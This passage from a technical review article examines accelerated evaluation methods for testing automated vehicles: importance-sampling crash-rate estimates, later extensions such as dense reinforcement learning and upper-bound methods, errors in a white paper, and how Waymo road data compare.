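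In the white paper, Zhao and Peng set a target of showing with 80% confidence that an automated vehicle is 90% safer than human drivers, and said this would take 11 billion miles. They give no derivation, and the figure is hard to reproduce. If "90% safer" means one fatal crash per billion miles instead of one per 100 million, the cut-in paper's formula gives about 41 billion miles for an estimate within 20%. Showing only that the rate is below one per billion, with 80% confidence, would take 1.6 billion miles without a fatal crash. Even a thousandfold reduction from 11 billion would leave 11 million miles, far more than the few thousand in the cut-in study.

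Another figure is plainly a slip. Zhao and Peng estimate that a test driver in a city covers at most 200 miles in an eight-hour shift, and write that three shifts a day would take about 3,300 days, "more than 9 years to reach 100 million miles". At 600 miles a day, a car would cover only about 2 million miles in 3,300 days, and would need more than 450 years to cover 100 million. The accompanying press release, Mcity's *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017), correctly gives 2 million miles for nearly a decade of round-the-clock testing.

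The press release made other claims sound stronger. Its headline and text both dropped "up to" from the 99.9% saving. It described the method as based on more than 25 million miles of real driving, the combined mileage of two Michigan trials, but the cut-in model used only the 1.33 million miles from the 98 sedans with cameras, about 5% of the total. Both the white paper and Mcity described the accuracy check as a comparison of accelerated and "real-world simulations". In the cut-in study, the check compared two simulations, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean a comparison with real driving.

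Zhao and Peng cautioned that the available data was far from enough to test highly automated vehicles, which must handle many more situations than following a car or reacting to a cut-in. They wanted to add left turns, street crossings, oncoming traffic, single-vehicle crashes, pedestrians and cyclists. They also listed missing hazards, including snow and fog that interfere with sensors, drivers who run red lights, and gestures from other drivers.

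## Extensions, criticism and later citations, 2018 to 2026

The white paper's range of 300 to 100,000 came from a companion study of car-following, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*. As in the group's 2015 work, the model draws a new acceleration for the leader every 0.3 seconds, now from a simple formula and up to 119 times in a run:

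next acceleration = 0.034 + 0.85 × current acceleration − 0.0014 × current speed + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.39 metres per second squared. The group fitted these numbers to 163,332 stretches of car-following recorded by the same 98 sedans.

When the group made the lead car more erratic by drawing its accelerations from a wide uniform distribution, a million runs gave no usable crash rate, because its speeding up and braking mostly cancelled out. They instead calculated the most likely sequence of accelerations that would end in a crash at a chosen moment, and shifted the average of each draw towards that sequence. They picked the moment at random for each run, since a crash can come early or late. The equations of the tested car's own controller were simple in this case, but the calculation requires them, and Zhao had criticised worst-case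 search for much the same requirement.

| | Conflict | Crash | Moderate-to-fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at natural frequencies | 1.07 million | 430 million | 420 million |
| Runs in the accelerated test | 3,260 | 3,840 | 3,100 |
| Acceleration factor | 328 | 112,000 | 135,000 |

These factors count runs, so they include no saving from skipped driving. The equivalent figure for crashes in the cut-in study was 106.

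The crash factor is probably so large in part because the model makes hard braking too rare. With the fitted numbers, the leader's acceleration has a standard deviation of about 0.75 metres per second squared. Emergency braking at 6 metres per second squared is eight standard deviations from the average, and the model would produce it about once in ten million years of continuous driving. Real drivers brake that hard far more often. Understating hard braking makes crashes too rare, which tends to overstate the saving.

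The accelerated runs revealed a dangerous pattern in which the lead vehicle speeds up, the automated car accelerates to catch up, and the lead vehicle then brakes hard just as the automated car overshoots. Neither the Euro NCAP protocols nor the ISO standard tests of the time included this pattern.

### A closer fit to the cut-in data

The group's other extension dealt with the tail of the cut-in data. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* that when one curve is fitted to all the data, ordinary cut-ins dominate the fit, so the error among the dangerous ones can be large. They divided each distribution into segments and fitted each segment separately, which raised the number of parameters from 4 to 18. For inverse time to collision, for example, they used two normal curves for the bulk of the data and an exponential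 for the tail.

The crash estimate then converged after 7,840 simulated cut-ins on average, compared with 12,320 using single exponentials for the accelerated test and about 55 million using crude Monte Carlo. A longer version of the study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017), also reports how many simulations the search took, which the original cut-in paper left out. The search took 24,000 simulations with segments and 30,000 with single exponentials, more than the tests themselves. When the search is included, the version with segments needs 25% fewer simulations than single exponentials instead of 36% fewer, and crude Monte Carlo needs about 1,700 times as many instead of about 7,000 times.

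Both sampling methods gave similar crash probabilities, so within this study the segments improved efficiency with little change to the estimate. But the probability was 0.74 per million cut-ins, about a ninth of the 6.7 per million implied by the test counts in the original work. Huang and colleagues do not discuss the difference. A closer fit to the tail could explain it, though the simulated car may also have changed. The gap is much larger than the 20% error allowed for sampling, even though both models were built from the same recordings.

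With the longer version, testers also no longer had to guess settings that would produce crashes in the first round. They could start by counting any run in which the range or time to collision fell below a generous threshold, then tighten the threshold each round until only crashes counted. Huang and colleagues also suggested keeping a small share of the draws, such as 1%, in every segment. Otherwise, a segment with no crashes in one round would disappear from all later rounds and could bias the result.

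### The Mcity ABC test

In *Mcity ABC Test* (2019), Peng applied the idea to track testing. He was responding to two deaths in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona and a Tesla driver died in California while using Autopilot. He argued that highly automated vehicles should pass an independent minimum safety test on a closed track before they use public roads, much as people must pass a driving test. He thought the Mcity procedure could become a voluntary standard. He also warned that no test could prove a vehicle completely safe, because other road users cause some crashes.

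The A in ABC stands for accelerated evaluation, which covers car-following, lane changes and left turns. Seven of the ten most common crash situations identified by the US road safety regulator involve one of these. B stands for behaviour competence, a list of 35 ordinary scenarios that fit on the Mcity track. Low-speed shuttles need only 16 of them. C stands for corner cases, which push a vehicle to its limits. For example, a tester might check whether a vehicle that relies on cameras can recognise a black car on a dark night.

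Peng wanted to run all of this on a track because developers' simulators are often incompatible and contain trade secrets. Testers would choose speeds and distances at random within set limits so manufacturers could not tune a vehicle to known cases. To keep the test fair, every vehicle would face the same number of cases at each level of difficulty. Peng gave the example of 30 cut-ins, each worth points.

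In this form, accelerated evaluation had become mainly a way to choose difficult tests, because thirty cut-ins are too few to measure a crash rate. The accelerated simulation took 57,700 cut-ins to do that. A points score would be harder to game than one from a fixed test matrix, but its relation to crashes per mile would be just as unclear.

### From one cut-in to continuous traffic

Other researchers first applied the method to the same scenario. In 2018, Xu, Zou and Sun used it on cut-ins recorded in Shanghai, together with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and varies its best candidates. They reported improvements of 35% in efficiency and 23% in accuracy.

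A cut-in involves two vehicles for a few seconds, but Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), also at Michigan, wanted to test a vehicle over miles of highway with many other vehicles around it. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, they explain that importance sampling becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of random variables grows.

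The reason is that the likelihood ratios of separate draws multiply. If each altered draw raises the average squared weight by 5%, the average is about 2.7 times as large after 20 draws, which is manageable. After 1,000 draws it is about 10²¹ times as large, and the number of tests needed grows with it. A traffic simulation in which every nearby driver makes a choice every second reaches 1,000 draws within a few miles.

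Feng and colleagues solved this by altering very few draws. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles and take only a moment, so most of what the surrounding drivers do has no effect on the result. Their simulated drivers choose among 33 manoeuvres once a second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. At each step, the simulation works as follows:

1. For each possible manoeuvre by each nearby car, multiply how often drivers make it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested vehicle.
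2. Add up these products for each car, and select the car with the highest total if it exceeds a threshold.
3. Draw that car's manoeuvre from a distribution that favours the dangerous choices, mixed with the natural one in case the estimates are wrong.
4. Let every other car drive naturally, with a weight of 1.

The group estimated the crash chances using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the outcomes of repeated trials. It used two standard driver models in place of the tested vehicle, so testers do not need access to the vehicle's software. If the models behave differently from the real vehicle, the method becomes less efficient, but the likelihood ratios still correct the average.

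The simulation altered about 1.6% of the manoeuvres by nearby cars, or about six per mile. To keep the error within 30%, it needed about 500 times fewer tests than natural traffic for one test vehicle and about 6,000 times fewer for a safer one. In further runs on 500 processor cores, the computing time for the first vehicle fell from about 19 hours to just over three minutes. The simulated traffic closely matched the recorded speeds and gaps, but its drivers could not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, so it leaves out crashes that follow an emergency stop.

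In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues went further by using neural networks to choose the surrounding cars' manoeuvres. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), they trained the networks only on safety-critical moments, so the uneventful driving that makes up most of the data did not slow the training. They then drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic to what the vehicle perceived. They reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic. With simulated traffic, no crew has to bring a second car into position for each cut-in test on a track.

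### When the search misses a way of failing

To use any of these methods, a tester must know at least roughly which cases are dangerous. If a search misses one way of crashing, the tester will almost never sample it and the estimated crash rate will be too low. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that the estimate can still look precise when this happens. Two of their coauthors, Lam and Zhao, had helped develop the original method.

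Their proof concerns a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, where very high and very low values cause failures. Suppose that values above 4 and below −3 cause failures, but the tester has found only the high ones and so samples from a normal distribution centred on 4. The true failure probability is about 1,380 per million. The tester would have to draw about 800 billion values, on average, to see one below −3, so the estimate settles at about 32 per million, 44 times too low. The measured error is small because the high failures give similar results. In principle, the likelihood ratio still makes the estimate correct on average, but only by including draws below −3, which the tester will never see.

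Arief and colleagues found the same problem in a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions. When restricted to a single bell curve, the cross-entropy method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its measured error was mostly under 5%. It performed well with two bell curves.

The cut-in paper was less exposed to this problem because its exponential distributions stretch the dangerous tail instead of concentrating on one spot. The group also ran the slow simulation at natural frequencies, and the two sets of results would have disagreed if the accelerated method had missed a large group of crashes. A tester who adopts the method to avoid the slow simulation loses that check.

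Arief and colleagues responded by replacing the exact estimate with an upper bound. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run a first batch of tests, using any search method, and record which ones fail.
2. Assume that a failed case would still fail if any of its variables were more extreme. It follows that any case milder in every respect than a safe test is also safe.
3. Treat as safe only cases that this rule proves safe, and count all the rest as failures. A neural network simplifies the boundary without marking any unproven case as safe.
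4. Find the most likely case in each part of the enlarged failure region, centre a bell curve on each, and estimate the region's total probability by importance sampling.

The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least as high as the true failure probability. Sampling error can still make the estimate too low, but the tester can limit the chance that it falls more than a chosen percentage below the true value. A poor first batch makes the bound too high, which is safer than underestimating the crash rate. In a car-following example, Arief and colleagues reported that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million took about 1,000 simulation runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo.

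The guarantee depends on the assumption in step 2, and the proof also requires normally distributed inputs. Arief and colleagues say their own car-following example only comes close to meeting the assumption. For cut-ins, the choice of variables determines whether the assumption holds. If the tester uses range and closing speed, a shorter range and a faster approach are both more dangerous, as the assumption requires.

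It can fail with range and time to collision, the variables in the cut-in paper. If the time to collision is 1 second and the other car is 10 metres ahead, the gap closes at 10 metres per second, and the simulated car can just avoid a crash. If the other car is 40 metres ahead with the same time to collision, the gap closes at 40 metres per second and a crash is unavoidable. The shorter range is safer, so a tester who treated short ranges as the extreme cases would lose the guarantee.

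### What later papers cite it for

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 363 citations of the cut-in paper in April 2026. Some later researchers cite the Michigan work as a standard example of testing with fewer scenarios. Gao, Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Deep-Learning-Based Heterogeneous Driver Models*, credit it with reaching the same test results from fewer scenarios. Arief and colleagues took the term "accelerated evaluation" from the Michigan work.

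Gao and colleagues also criticise such methods for sampling from a fixed set of scenarios in which all the surrounding drivers follow the same model. They sorted drivers recorded on German highways into aggressive, normal and conservative groups, trained a model of each, and made tests harder by adding aggressive drivers or moving them around. The criticism is only partly fair to the cut-in paper, whose distributions already include the aggressive drivers in the recordings. Adding more of them makes the tests more dangerous, but to recover a crash rate, the tester must know how common such drivers are and weight the results to match.

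Recent work also draws on the newer learning-based methods, sometimes to find failures rather than to estimate crash rates. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that such methods can actively expose failures. Finding failures helps developers fix a vehicle, but it does not require the weighting that turns simulated crashes into a crash rate.

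### What road data now show

When the cut-in paper appeared, Google's self-driving cars had covered too few miles to measure their crash rate well. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven enough to measure the rate for some types of crash. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% (841) fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

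Those two figures imply that the fleet had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. With 185 events, the sampling error is about 9% at 80% confidence, well below the 20% that Zhao and colleagues allowed. Simulation is therefore no longer needed to estimate the rate of this type of crash precisely for this fleet.

The comparison with human drivers is less certain than the count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That human rate is about twice the 2013 national rate of police-reported crashes, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on which roads and crashes are included. Hughes (2026), in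 *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

Even this record is too short to estimate the rate of fatal crashes. At the 2013 national average, human drivers would have fewer than three fatal crashes in 270 million miles, while the cut-in paper's standard requires 41.

A fleet's total mileage also combines different software versions. Huang and colleagues pointed out that Google and Tesla kept updating their software during road testing, so the newest version had covered far fewer miles than the total. Before releasing an update, a company needs to know whether it is safer than the last version, and driving hundreds of millions of miles to find out would mean testing it on the public. Companies also lack fleet records when they are new or when they enter a city or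 type of weather in which they haven't driven. They still depend on simulation and track tests for these decisions.

An operator could also use road data to check how far to trust those simulations. It could run its software through a cut-in model and compare the predicted rate of cut-in crashes with its fleet's actual rate on the road. The original paper did not make this comparison.
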